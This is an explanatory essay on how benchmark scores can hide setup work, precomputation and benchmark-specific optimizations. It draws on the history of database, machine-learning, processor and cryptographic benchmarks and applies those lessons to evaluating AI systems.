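# Accounting for precomputation, setup and hidden work when evaluating AI capabilities

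## What a benchmark score includes and leaves out

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing computer systems. It produces a score, such as the share of exam questions that a language model answers correctly or the number of bank transactions that a database completes each second. The score records what happened during the test, but it may omit work done beforehand, help that the system received from other software or from people, and the amount of computation behind each answer. Two systems can therefore reach equal scores with very different amounts of work, help and computation.

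Database companies faced this problem in the 1980s, and two of their terms are also useful for AI. The *system under test* is everything whose performance the score describes, excluding the equipment that does the measuring. In a database test, it includes the computer and its database software, but not the second machine that imitates bank tellers sending requests. *Run rules* are the written conditions a test must meet for its result to count, such as a minimum database size.

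### The stages of an AI result

Most AI benchmarks consist of test items, each with an input and an expected output. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed language for describing such benchmarks, calls the dataset "the exam" and the benchmark taker the "AI-system". That system may be a single model, a model with a carefully tuned prompt, several models working together, or models combined with ordinary code. Two scores published under the same model's name can therefore come from quite different systems.

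A benchmark score reflects work done at several stages. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. Later training uses sample answers, human ratings or problems with checkable solutions, and those problems may resemble the benchmark closely or not at all. Somebody then writes a *scaffold*, or harness, which is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and retries. During *inference*, the trained model produces its answers. Evaluators often report the computation this uses, called *inference compute*, in tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes) or in dollars. Finally, a program checks each answer against the expected one, or a second language model grades it using a written scoring guide.

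Evaluators add their own work through *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, for instance by rewording instructions or raising the "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives guidance on these choices. The Network says that the choice of hosting company also matters, because providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

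A headline score shows almost none of this. For example, the *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that prompting, reasoning effort, tool access and harness all materially affect results, but acknowledges that its own tables do not systematically report those conditions for each score. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Database testing was in a similar state forty years earlier.

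### The bank transaction

*Thousands of DebitCredit Transactions-Per-Second* (Gray and Levine, 2005) traces the best-known database test to 1973, when Bank of America wanted to replace paper records in its branches with an online system. The bank had 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts, and needed to handle 100 transactions per second at peak. One vendor bid $5 million and another $25 million. Buyers gained a new way to compare systems by dividing each price by the required speed, which gave $50,000 and $250,000 per transaction per second for the two bids.

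The transaction was simple. When a teller's request arrived, the system updated the customer's account, added a line to a history file, updated the teller and branch records, and sent a reply. IBM used a version of it internally under the code name TP1, and by the mid-1980s rival vendors were advertising their TP1 speeds. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, identifies two flaws in those claims. Vendors ran TP1 as a batch job, with no network or users, so the system skipped much of the work a real bank's system would do. The test was also loosely defined, and nobody supervised it.

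TPC-B, a later test of the same kind, shows the effect of leaving out the users. According to the TPC, the industry body that wrote it, programs submit the transactions, and each program sends its next one as soon as the last has finished. Human tellers pause between customers, and a bank's computer must keep a connection open to every teller during those pauses. It must also translate each message to and from the teller's screen. A computer running a batch test like TPC-B doesn't have to do this work, so it can use its capacity for the database.

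Jim Gray, a database researcher at Tandem Computers, responded with a fuller version of the test, called DebitCredit. About two dozen people from universities, vendors and customers contributed, and the magazine *Datamation* published a short version on 1 April 1985. The full paper, *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (1985), is credited to "Anon et al." DeWitt and Levine recall in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (2008) that Gray wanted to protect the contributors who had supplied results, and also found the name funny.

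DebitCredit put the message handling back and added three constraints. First, 95 percent of transactions had to finish in under one second, so a vendor could not raise throughput by letting requests pile up while tellers waited. Second, the database had to grow with the claimed speed, with 10 million accounts for 100 transactions per second and 1 million for 10. According to DeWitt and Levine, Gray wanted to stop vendors from shrinking the database until it fitted in memory, where data can be accessed far faster than on disk. Computers of the day had 2 to 4 megabytes of memory, and the full account table took up a gigabyte. Third, vendors had to state what the system cost.

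That figure, which Shanley describes as the total system cost, covered only five years of hardware and software in the machine room, including installation and maintenance. It left out terminals, communication lines, software development and staff. The authors called this a "myopic vendor's view" and estimated that it captured about a fifth of the cost of ownership. A cash machine, for example, cost $50,000 over five years, while the central hardware to support it cost $5,000. They defended the narrow measure by saying that it matched the bids on which customers bought systems.

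The paper also contains an early example of *amortization*, which means spreading a one-time cost over all the later uses that benefit from it. Two companion tests, Sort and Scan, measured single jobs, and charging the whole price of a computer to one job would have made no sense. The paper instead divides the five-year price by the number of hours in five years. A sorting job that used $195,000 worth of equipment and software for an hour cost $4.30.

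Anon and colleagues acknowledged that their measure left out some work. They worried that it ignored the time a system needs to restart after a crash. The score also excluded setup time. The fastest system in their comparison reached 400 transactions per second at the lowest cost per unit of speed. They estimated that it would need six months of expert time before it could run the test at all, although they had set up DebitCredit from scratch in a week. Customers who tried to match the vendors' figures typically reported costs three to five times as high and a small fraction of the speed. Anon and colleagues suspected that this was because vendors tuned their systems perfectly for the test, while customers were occupied with getting theirs to work.

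### Vendors drop the rules

DebitCredit had no more supervision than TP1, and Shanley reports that vendors often deleted its key requirements to improve their results. In July 1988 the database company Oracle announced 265 transactions per second on an IBM mainframe, compared with Tandem's record of 241. Tech Monitor (1988) reports that Oracle also explained how others could inflate such numbers through the size of the database, the choice of programming language, the use of several processors, and the way they measured the share of transactions that met the one-second target.

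A dispute from about 1990 shows how much dropping a single rule could matter. Pyramid Technology published fast results for Oracle's database on its own machines. James Sha, an Oracle vice-president, objected that the account table was only 10 megabytes and sat entirely in memory, when a properly scaled test required at least 2 gigabytes. Under the 1985 rules, 10 megabytes is the right size for a system that completes one transaction per second. Sha also complained that Pyramid counted only the cost of the hardware, leaving out five years of maintenance and the disks to hold 90 days of history. In its reply, as Tech Monitor reported it, Pyramid addressed a different complaint, about old figures for competitors, and promised an independent test.

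On 10 August 1988 the analyst Omri Serlin, a contributor to the 1985 paper, convinced eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to settle such arguments. The TPC credits Gray with encouraging him. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, appeared in November 1989 and formalized the rules for running DebitCredit. Vendors now had to include the terminals in the price and publish their test data in a full disclosure report. TPC-A also loosened the response-time limit slightly, to two seconds for 90 percent of transactions.

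The members then argued over whether to standardize the batch version too. Opponents said that a test without users or a network would produce artificially high speeds and low prices. Companies that sold only servers or database software replied that it resembled what their customers bought. They won, and TPC-B followed in August 1990. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second, at $25,500 per transaction per second. The first TPC-B result, published in mid-1991, was 103, at $4,167. The systems differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the network and users. But the TPC told readers not to compare the two benchmarks, and that warning made it acceptable to define the system under test without a network or users, the omission that had discredited TP1.

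### Four questions about a score

The TPC-B argument turned on what buyers wanted to know, and the same is true of AI results. The International Network advises evaluators to settle the purpose of an evaluation first, because it shapes every decision that follows. People commonly bring four questions to a score:

- Which system is better?
- What does a result cost in use?
- What could the system do with the best preparation?
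- How well does it handle something new?

The same hidden work can matter for some of these questions and not for others, as an invented example shows. A city wants software that answers questions about its building code, and it tries two products on the same 100 questions. Product A searches the code afresh for each question. It gets 80 right and costs $1 per question. Product B uses an annotated index of the city's code, which its makers spent $10,000 preparing beforehand. It gets 85 right at 10 cents per question. The results don't include the $10,000.

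If the city only wants to know which product answers more questions correctly, it can accept the 85. The index comes with Product B, so it is part of the system being tested, and the work of making it does not change how many answers are right. A researcher who wants to compare the language models inside the two products needs a different test, one that gives the index to both models or to neither. The International Network similarly advises that grading should always be the same for every model, but that how far evaluators should standardize prompts and settings depends on what they are trying to learn.

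The cost in use has to include the $10,000, and its effect on the cost per answer depends on the number of questions. If the city pays for the index itself, B costs $100.10 per answer over 100 questions, about a hundred times as much as A. The two products break even at roughly 11,000 questions, and over 100,000 questions B's cost falls to 20 cents per answer. Any single figure for B's cost per answer therefore depends on an assumption about how much the city will use it.

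An evaluator who asks what a system could do with the best preparation should not penalize B for its index, because careful preparation is what this evaluator wants to see. The fair step would be to build an equally good index for A. Gray and his colleagues designed their Sort test in this spirit, to measure what the best programmers could achieve "using all the mean tricks in the system". Their Scan test measured what an ordinary business programmer would get from the same machine. The two results often differed by a factor of five or ten. Both numbers were correct, but a customer who had ordinary programmers and planned around the Sort figure would have been badly disappointed.

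Of the four, performance on something new is the hardest to infer from a score. NIST's *New Report* (2026) points out that one accuracy figure can stand for two quantities: how a system did on a fixed set of questions, or how it would do on the wider population of similar ones. More questions about the same building code would test the wider population, and B's index would still help. A test on a neighbouring city's code differs more from the original. If B gets only 70 right there without an index, 85 was a poor guide to how well it handles unfamiliar rules, and the evaluator should leave the index out of the test. If B's makers can instead produce an index for any city on request, the evaluator should give them the new code at the start of the test and count the time and money they spend indexing it.

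## Precomputation and setup time

The annotated index in the building-code example is a case of *precomputation*, work done before measurement starts that makes the measured work cheaper. A short formula gives its effect on cost. Let *S* be the cost of the setup, *n* the number of times people use the result, and *q* the cost of each use once the setup is in place. Then:

average cost per use = S/n + q

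Now let q₀ be the cost of each use without the setup. The setup is worth its cost when S/n + q is less than q₀. Moving q to the other side and solving for n gives the break-even point:

n = S/(q₀ − q)

Suppose a company's managers repeatedly query a database for revenue by region, and each query takes 30 minutes. The database administrator builds a summary table of regional totals, which takes 600 minutes and cuts each query to 1 minute. The break-even point is 600/(30 − 1), or about 20.7 queries, so the table saves time overall from the 21st query. After 20 queries, the total computer time is 620 minutes with the table and 600 without it. After 21, it is 621 minutes with the table and 630 without it.

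This assumes that every query can use the table. If only a share *p* can, and the rest still take 30 minutes, the average saving per query falls to p(q₀ − q) and the break-even point rises to S/(p(q₀ − q)). If a quarter of the managers' queries can use the table, it saves time overall from the 83rd query instead of the 21st.

Benchmark designers set both n and p, whether or not they mean to. Leaving S out of the score treats n as infinite. Publishing the queries in advance lets a vendor prepare for all of them, which makes p equal to 1. The TPC did both with its TPC-D benchmark.

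### Stored answers in TPC-D

TPC-D, released in 1995, tested *decision support*, the analysis of a company's accumulated records. It modelled a wholesale supplier using eight tables, 17 fixed queries, and two update functions that added and deleted orders. In the one-terabyte version, the largest table had about six billion rows. The TPC wanted to represent *ad hoc* queries, which users make up as they go along, so the database administrator cannot prepare for them.

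By 1998 database companies could prepare for expected queries with a *materialized view*, a stored table of results that the database keeps up to date as the underlying records change. As Redmond Channel Partner's *Shiloh, W2K Advanced Server Get Serious Test* (1999) explains, an administrator who knows what users will ask can set one up in advance. The database then answers from the stored table without any change to the query.

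TPC-D partly defended against precomputed answers by filling in query details, such as dates, at random. The random numbers depended on when loading finished, so a vendor could not predict them. But a vendor could store intermediate totals instead of exact answers. The first query, for instance, totals the quantities and prices of goods shipped up to a given date. A table with one row of totals for each shipping date and order status has only a few thousand rows, and the database can use it to answer the query for any date without reading the six billion rows of original data.

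The second version of the specification (TPC, 1998) allowed stored copies and totals if the database managed them itself, kept them current, and required no changes to the queries. The load test could include queries run to build such totals. Vendors had to measure and report the load time from the creation of the first table until the system was ready to run, including the time spent building indexes. The load time appeared on the summary sheet but did not count toward the performance score, and a TPC slide on the rules describes it as "not a primary metric".

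The score did include the time for the two update functions, partly so that the work of keeping stored tables current would lower vendors' scores. The effect turned out to be small because of how the TPC combined the times. The single-user "power" score was 3,600 divided by the geometric mean of the query and update times, multiplied by the database size in gigabytes. With 17 queries and two updates, the geometric mean is the 19th root of the product of all 19 times, so halving the time of a ten-second query raises the score exactly as much as halving the time of a one-hour query.

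Three TPC results cover Oracle databases running on Sun computers with 64 processors and one terabyte of data. *Sun Starfire Ultra Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8* (1998) came first. Two sheets titled *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999) followed in January and February. Oracle8i was the version that introduced materialized views.

| | April 1998 | January 1999 | February 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
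| Load time | 27 h 2 min | 38 h 2 min | 46 h 59 min |
| Query 1 | 3,616.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Query 5 | 1,315.5 s | 4.3 s | 0.7 s |
| Query 9 | 2,073.4 s | 588.3 s | 593.1 s |
| All 17 queries, one after another | 11,708 s | 1,899 s | 1,601 s |
| Power score | 8,870.6 | 70,343.7 | 121,824.7 |

The later machines had different disks and processors about 19 percent faster, so stored results don't account for the whole improvement. But the faster processors can explain only a small part of the drop from an hour to a fifth of a second.

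From April to January, the load grew by 11 hours and each pass through the 17 queries became about 2 hours 43 minutes shorter. By the break-even formula, with the extra load time as S, a customer who ran the same queries would recover that time on the fifth pass. From January to February, the load grew by almost nine more hours, but each pass became only five minutes shorter. The customer would need 109 passes to recover that extra time, yet the power score rose by 73 percent.

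The geometric mean explains the difference. Oracle cut query 14 from 94.7 seconds to 0.5, which alone raised the score by roughly 30 percent. The TPC limited the gain by counting any time shorter than a thousandth of the longest query's time as equal to that thousandth. Query 9, which took almost ten minutes, hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the February machine also ran without RAID, a way of storing data redundantly across disks.

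The penalty for slower updates was too small to offset such gains. The function that added orders took 40 percent longer in January than it had the previous April, but the score uses a geometric mean of 19 times, so this slowdown lowers it by less than 2 percent. Oracle's price per unit of performance also fell from $1,508 to $283 between April and February, even though the price of the whole system rose from $8.5 million to $10.2 million.

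### The million-dollar query

Oracle used one of these queries as an advertisement. In November 1998 its chief executive, Larry Ellison, offered $1 million to anyone who could run query 5 on Microsoft's SQL Server 7.0 at at least one percent of Oracle's speed. Oracle's time was 71 seconds. *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (Enterprise Systems Journal, 1999) reports that IBM then ran the query in under a second on a system that cost $6.1 million, compared with $9.7 million for Oracle's. IBM's result sheet (1999) lists 0.8 seconds for query 5 with a single user. Query 9 took more than 20 minutes in the same test.

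Microsoft (1999) announced in March that it had solved "the same business problem" on a $600,000 system, using a companion product called OLAP Services. The webcast featured Jim Gray, who had led the work on DebitCredit and now worked at Microsoft. In *All's Fair?*, Otey (1999) gives Microsoft's time as 1.075 seconds, and points out that the result came after Ellison had closed the contest and that TPC-D did not allow OLAP Services. He still thought the reply was fair. In his view, Oracle had followed the benchmark's rules but defeated its purpose, because a test of ad hoc queries makes little sense when the database has already added up the answers.

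The vendors had a good defence, since customers wanted the feature. In Enterprise Systems Journal's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights*, IBM's Jeff Jones says that it arose from customers' need to analyse large amounts of data, and that faster queries more than made up for the work of maintaining the tables. Microsoft had complained about materialized views in TPC-D, but it was already planning to add them to the next version of its own database. Its product manager, Barry Goffe, acknowledged that queries that used to take hours now took seconds, but noted that some of the work had moved into the updates. The analyst Mike Schiff rightly said that the tables are excellent for people who know their queries, but no help to people who have guessed wrong or keep asking new ones. In the formula, p is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second.

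### TPC-H, TPC-R and TPC-DS

The TPC's members came to the same view in February 1999. They decided that TPC-D was being used to represent two kinds of business at once, and voted to replace it with two benchmarks (Shanley, 1999, *TPC Benchmark Status*). TPC-R, for business reporting, allowed administrators to store precomputed answers, on the assumption that they knew the queries in advance. TPC-H, for ad hoc queries, prohibited this. The two used the same database and scoring method, but the TPC told people not to compare the results. Shanley also reports an argument for keeping an ad hoc test even for companies with routine reports. Specialists had told the TPC that quick answers lead users to ask new questions, whose answers nobody has precomputed yet.

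TPC-H treats its queries as unknown in advance, although they are public and vendors know them as well as they knew TPC-D's. Its rules therefore limit how vendors can use that knowledge. Nambiar and Poess explain in *The Making of TPC-DS* (2006) that vendors may not join or total tables in advance and may index only single columns. They call this method artificial but very robust. Vendors can still benefit from knowing the queries, since engineers can tune the software that plans each query to suit the published ones. TPC-H also left load time out of its main score, and Nambiar and Poess say that vendors therefore gave load time little attention.

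TPC-R attracted hardly any interest, and the TPC withdrew it in January 2006. Nambiar and Poess give a reason why hardware companies might not like a test that doesn't count the work of preparing stored answers. Scores on such a test don't rise in proportion to a machine's resources, and a company selling bigger computers wants a test on which those computers do better.

The TPC-DS design put both kinds of query back into one benchmark. It modelled a retailer that sold through stores, a catalogue and a website. Vendors could build elaborate summary tables for the catalogue data, about a quarter of the total, but only basic indexes for the rest. Some of the setup time also counted against their score. The 2006 formula divided the number of queries by the sum of the time for two query runs, the time for a round of updates between them, and one percent of the load time for each simulated user.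 The second query run stopped vendors from postponing maintenance of their tables until after the test.

The one percent amounts to an assumption about n. Each user ran 99 queries twice, or 198 queries. Adding one percent of the load time for every 198 queries spreads the whole load time over 19,800 queries, or 200 passes through the set, however many users the vendor chose to simulate. Oracle's last nine hours of loading in 1999 would still have been worthwhile on those terms, because they needed 109 passes to save as much time as they took. Nambiar and Poess conceded that the size of the percentage might look arbitrary, but any fixed percentage implies some number of uses.

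The TPC took another six years to release the benchmark. The Register's *New standard test of Big Data bang per system buck rolls out* (2012) describes a score that still included the timed load. The TPC (2024) has since published version 4.0.0 of the specification.

### Timing rules for machine learning

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks for machine-learning hardware and software, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), timing starts when the system first touches the training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target quality on the validation data. The measured time excludes three kinds of work.

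MLPerf does not count the time spent starting up the computers, which can depend on how busy a shared cluster is. It also excludes up to 20 minutes for creating the model, including compiling it into efficient machine instructions. The public datasets in MLPerf are much smaller than those that companies train on, so a large machine may finish a benchmark in a few minutes. If compilation takes 18 minutes and training takes 2, compilation would make up 90 percent of the total if both were counted. In a commercial training run that lasts two weeks, the same 18 minutes would be less than 0.1 percent. Mattson and colleagues set the 20-minute limit so that vendors would not use compilation methods too slow or expensive for ordinary use.

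The rules also exclude the time spent converting the dataset into a format the system can read quickly, because engineers do this once and amortize it over many training runs. The exclusion doesn't cover *augmentation*, which means altering the examples during training, for instance by cropping a photograph differently on each pass so that the model doesn't learn one fixed image. Mattson and colleagues prohibit vendors from making all the crops beforehand and calling this reformatting, since augmentation is part of the repeated work of training.

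*MLPerf HPC* (Farrell et al., 2021), a version of the benchmark for supercomputers, differs by counting the time a system needs to copy data from shared storage to the disks beside its processors. Scientific datasets can be so large that this copying is a substantial part of the job.

With large language models, much more of the work goes untimed. In 2023 MLCommons added a benchmark based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A full training run would have cost too much for a test, so each vendor started from the same partly trained copy and timed only a later stretch of training. In 2025 MLCommons replaced it with Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model from Meta, and vendors started from weights that Meta had already trained. This is fair for comparing hardware, because every vendor starts from the same point. But the published time, often a few minutes, leaves out the earlier training, so it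 doesn't show how long it takes to train such a model from scratch.

MLPerf's inference benchmark allows some preparation of the inputs, such as resizing images, before the clock starts. In *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, Reddi, Cheng, Kanter and colleagues (2020) reason that no choice of what to leave untimed is neutral, since a device with its own camera can deliver images in an ideal format while a web service has to accept whatever people send. Vendors may also convert the model to less precise numbers to make it faster, but they may not retrain it.

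Submitters may not store answers for reuse either, and they have to run tests that can expose such caching. Reddi and colleagues accept that real services cache answers. Google Translate, for example, does not retranslate "I love you" each time somebody types it. But the share of repeated requests varies greatly between applications, and the test datasets are small enough for a large system to store completely. Caching would therefore put p at 1 in the test and at some unknown, lower value in use, as materialized views did in TPC-D.

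AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, compares training algorithms on fixed hardware. Most of the hidden work is in choosing *hyperparameters*, settings such as the size of each adjustment to the model. A researcher might try 200 combinations and report only the time of the best run. If nobody trains that model again, S is the cost of the other 199 runs and n is 1. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider, Nado and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to deal with this.

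In the "external tuning" contest, the entrant supplies one range of settings for all the training tasks. The organizers draw a small fixed number of combinations from it, five in the 2024 competition, and the fastest successful run sets the time. The other runs don't count toward the score, as if the entrant had tried all five at once on separate machines. Every entrant therefore gets the same amount of uncounted tuning, and an algorithm that needs 200 attempts to find good settings will probably do badly. In the "self-tuning" contest, any search for settings counts toward the time, and the time limit is longer. Entrants can still tune their algorithms before they enter, so the organizers also test them on altered versions of the tasks that entrants have not seen.

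### Precomputation in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied attacks in which precomputation isn't counted as work. They normally measure a cipher's strength by the work an attacker needs to find the secret key. With N possible keys, trying them one by one takes N/2 attempts on average. Martin Hellman's *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (1980) showed that an attacker who does some precomputation can then find the key with much less work.

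In Hellman's attack, the attacker chooses a message that they can later get encrypted with the victim's key. They first pick a key of their own, encrypt the message with it, and convert the result into another key. Repeating these steps with each new key produces a long chain of keys, of which the attacker stores only the first and last. After building enough chains to cover most possible keys, the attacker obtains the message encrypted with the victim's key and applies the same steps to it until the result matches the stored end of a chain. Rebuilding that chain from its beginning then usually reveals the victim's key.

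For a cipher with N possible keys, the preparation takes about N operations. Finding each key afterwards takes about N^(2/3) operations and a similar number of stored entries. The Data Encryption Standard, the US government cipher of the time, had 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. After the preparation, finding each key took about 170 billion operations, which Hellman estimated would cost between $1 and $100.

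With S equal to N and q₀ equal to N/2, the break-even formula gives n just above 2, so the table saves work only from the third key onward, even ignoring storage. The low figure for work per key is realistic for an intelligence agency that wants thousands of keys, but an attacker who wants only one would do about twice as much work with the table as by trying keys.

Treating precomputation as free can also lead to absurd conclusions, as Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange showed in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013). One of their examples is P-256, a standard elliptic curve that protects a lot of internet traffic. The usual attack needs about 2¹²⁸ operations for each key. Bernstein and Lange describe one that needs only about 2⁸⁵, roughly nine trillion times fewer, after about 2¹⁷⁰ operations of preparation. No one could complete that preparation, and even if someone did, they would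 have to break more than four trillion keys before it saved any work overall.

"Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete" stresses that P-256 users are in no danger. It criticizes the formal definition of security, which asked whether a fast attack exists and ignored the work needed to find it. Under that definition, an attack that already contains an enormous table of useful numbers counts as fast, even if making the table would take longer than breaking the cipher directly. The paper examines several remedies, including adding the hardware that holds the table to the measure of an attack's difficulty and counting only attacks that somebody could construct.

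### Pretraining as setup

The same formula applies to pretraining a language model, but S is so large that the result depends almost entirely on n. By a standard approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (the model's adjustable internal numbers) for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about two per parameter. A model therefore has to generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on before generation has used as much computation as pretraining.

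Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The model would have to write about 47 trillion tokens, or 47 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, to use as much compute as this training did. A service that gave a billion answers a day would reach that total in about seven weeks. A company that trained the model for itself and asked a million questions a day would need more than a century. These figures cover only the final pretraining run. Failed runs, smaller experiments and later training also belong in S.

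The average cost is easier to calculate than the break-even point, because q₀ depends on which alternative the model is compared with. The model cannot answer at all without pretraining, so the alternative has to be something else, such as a clerk or a small program written for one job. An evaluator can also count the cost of pretraining twice, because a customer who pays a developer for each token is probably already paying for some of it. For that customer, S is only what they spend themselves, for instance on writing prompts or building an index.

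Setup cost does not show whether a model was prepared with the test questions. Suppose two developers each spend $1 million preparing a model for a medical licensing exam. One uses textbooks, and the other uses last year's exam and its answers. If both models then answer the same number of questions, the setup cost per question, S/n, is identical. The second model may well score higher on last year's exam, but it will probably do worse with new patients because its preparation applies to few of their problems. Testing both models on new questions could show this difference, but the $1 million spent on each would still have to be counted separately.

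Hellman's table takes a lot of computation to build, but it works on keys that the attacker has never seen. A materialized view for query 1 takes little computation to build but is useless for most other queries. Pretraining on a broad collection of text resembles Hellman's table because the developer does it once and the model can then answer questions that nobody had thought of. It resembles the view to the extent that the text includes the benchmark's own questions. Training aimed at a particular kind of test falls between the two.

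The TPC could separate these effects because a materialized view is a distinct object. An administrator can delete it and run the query again, and the TPC could ban it from TPC-H without restricting the rest of the database. A language model stores what it learned from one exam in the same parameters as everything else from training, and developers have no reliable way to remove it alone. Evaluators who want to know how a model would do without that information usually have to change the questions.

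## Optimizations that help only the benchmark

Engineers use benchmarks to find where their products are slow, and the changes they then make may help all customers, some or none. A *benchmark special* is an optimization that raises a benchmark score without a matching benefit in real use. Suppose a benchmark sorts one particular list of a million names. A vendor who writes a faster sorting routine has improved the product, even if the only goal was to win the benchmark. Another vendor might gain the same number of points with a benchmark special, such as software that recognizes the list and prints a stored, sorted copy.

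A vendor's motive for adding a feature doesn't determine whether the feature helps only the benchmark. A former member of the database team at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) recalls in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007) that the TPC's tests led every company to add features to its product, including DEC. DEC's policy was to add such a feature only if some class of real applications could use it. Some of the features were still fairly narrow, and the team interpreted any unclear rule in its own favour.

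### Cache blocking and matrix300

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium founded by computer companies in 1988, publishes processor benchmarks. Its first suite, released in October 1989, contained ten programs, including a C compiler and a circuit simulator. For each program, SPEC divided the running time on an old DEC computer, the VAX-11/780, by the running time on the machine being tested. The overall score, the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios.

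One of the programs, matrix300, only multiplied large matrices. It spent 99 percent of its time on a single line of code, according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement. SPEC had included it to exercise the computer's memory. Multiplying two 300-by-300 matrices takes 27 million multiplications. The two matrices and their product fill about 2.2 megabytes, far more than fit in a typical workstation's cache, the small, fast memory close to the processor. In a straightforward program, newer data often pushes a number out of the cache before the processor needs it again, so the processor has to wait for main memory.

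*Cache blocking* avoids much of this waiting by changing the order of the 27 million multiplications, without reducing their number. The program divides the matrices into small squares, loads a few that fit in the cache together, and finishes the multiplications that involve them before it loads any more. Three squares of 50 by 50 numbers take up only 60 kilobytes, and the processor can use each number about 50 times per load from main memory.

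Vendors could get this optimization from KAP, a program by Kuck & Associates that restructured Fortran code before compilation. Case reported in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992) that KAP could speed up matrix300 by a factor of five or more. On IBM's Powerstation 550, an enhanced compiler made matrix300 over nine times faster, bringing it to about 730 times its speed on the VAX. The machine's ratios on the other programs ranged from just over 30 to just over 140. Eight of the ten programs hardly changed with the new compiler, and the only other one to benefit was nasa7, which also consisted of small mathematical routines. Because the SPECmark is a geometric mean of ten ratios, a ninefold gain on matrix300 alone would have multiplied the Powerstation's score by the tenth root of 9, an increase of about 25 percent.

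Case considered cache blocking a legitimate and important technique. He objected that matrix300 carried too much weight in the average, which exaggerated how much blocking would help ordinary programs. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suites, though other programs in those suites still did some matrix multiplication. In *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, Dixit describes such small routines as "prone to attack by compilers". He adds that some of the original programs now finished so quickly that timing errors were becoming a concern. Matrix300 took less than six seconds on some machines.

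Matrix300 had another weakness, closer to precomputation. Its input numbers were written into the program, so an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer before the timed run. SPEC responded by making all the programs in the new suites read their input from disk. When Case compared floating-point scores on the old and new suites, IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40 percent lower on the new one and Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored 17 percent lower. SPEC had also added nine programs, so matrix300 doesn't explain the whole difference.

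The computer designer John Mashey (1995) distinguished benchmarks that compiler writers had cracked through "frenzied efforts" from those that ordinary compiler progress had overtaken. He put matrix300 in the second group.

Something similar has happened in CPU 2026, SPEC's latest suites, released in May (SPEC, 2026). ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compares two versions of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. The newer one sped up sealcrypto, a program that searches encrypted data, by 63 percent on an Intel machine, 90 percent on an AMD machine and 129 percent on an Nvidia machine. The overall integer score rose by only about 4 to 6.5 percent, and sealcrypto accounts for most of that, since a 129 percent gain on one of the suite's 14 programs is enough to raise their geometric mean by 6 percent. ServeTheHome could not identify which of the many changes in LLVM caused the speedup.

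### Oracle's discrete transactions

Cache blocking had obvious uses outside the benchmark. In the early 1990s Oracle added a database feature that customers could buy and use, but rivals suspected it had hardly any use outside TPC tests.

An ordinary Oracle transaction changes the data as it runs and keeps the old values as *undo* information. The database uses them to cancel the transaction if something goes wrong, and to show a long-running query the data as it stood when the query began. A *discrete transaction* held back all its changes until the end and then applied them together, so the database did not have to produce undo information. This made short transactions faster.

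*Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (Levine, 1992) quoted Oracle's manual and listed the drawbacks of discrete transactions. A discrete transaction could not read its own changes, and it failed if it accessed the same row twice. It could change each block of the database only once, so programmers had to know how Oracle had physically arranged their records. A long report would stop with the error "snapshot too old" if it needed data that a discrete transaction had changed since the report began, even though running long reports alongside updates was one of Oracle's main selling points.

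The short bank transaction in TPC-A and TPC-B fitted these limits well because it changed each record only once. But it had to return the new account balance, which a discrete transaction could not read back in the normal way. In the TPC-A tests, the programmers got around this with a trigger, a procedure that the database runs automatically when a record changes.

Levine, who worked for Oracle's competitor Tandem, pointed out that the TPC-B result on one DEC computer had risen from 153 transactions per second with Oracle version 6 to 315 with version 7. The testers had also changed how the database looked up accounts, and Oracle had probably made other internal improvements, so the figures don't show how much discrete transactions contributed. Bob Devine (1992) replied from Berkeley that discrete transactions probably followed the letter of the TPC's rules but not their spirit. He thought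 it was more important to ask whether ordinary transactions did more work than some real applications needed, in which case a slimmed-down version could be useful.

The dispute reached the press in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding discrete transactions solely to inflate its TPC-A results. According to Tech Monitor, the firm argued that the option kept just enough of Oracle's safeguards to run TPC-A, and that few if any companies could use it in production. The Standish report covered results from IBM, Hewlett-Packard, DEC and others, which sold computers that ran Oracle's software. DEC was thus publishing results that used discrete transactions while its own database team, which competed with Oracle, was pushing the TPC to ban benchmark specials. That team could not think of a real application for discrete transactions.

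Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which did not mention benchmark specials or the "spirit" of the TPC. Shanley says Oracle had some justification. The rules already required vendors to use commercially available software, but a vendor could satisfy this requirement by putting a benchmark special into a product and selling it to everyone. The TPC never ruled on whether Oracle had done this. In September 1993 it adopted Clause 0.2, a general prohibition on benchmark specials, and began requiring vendors to get certified auditors' approval before publishing results.

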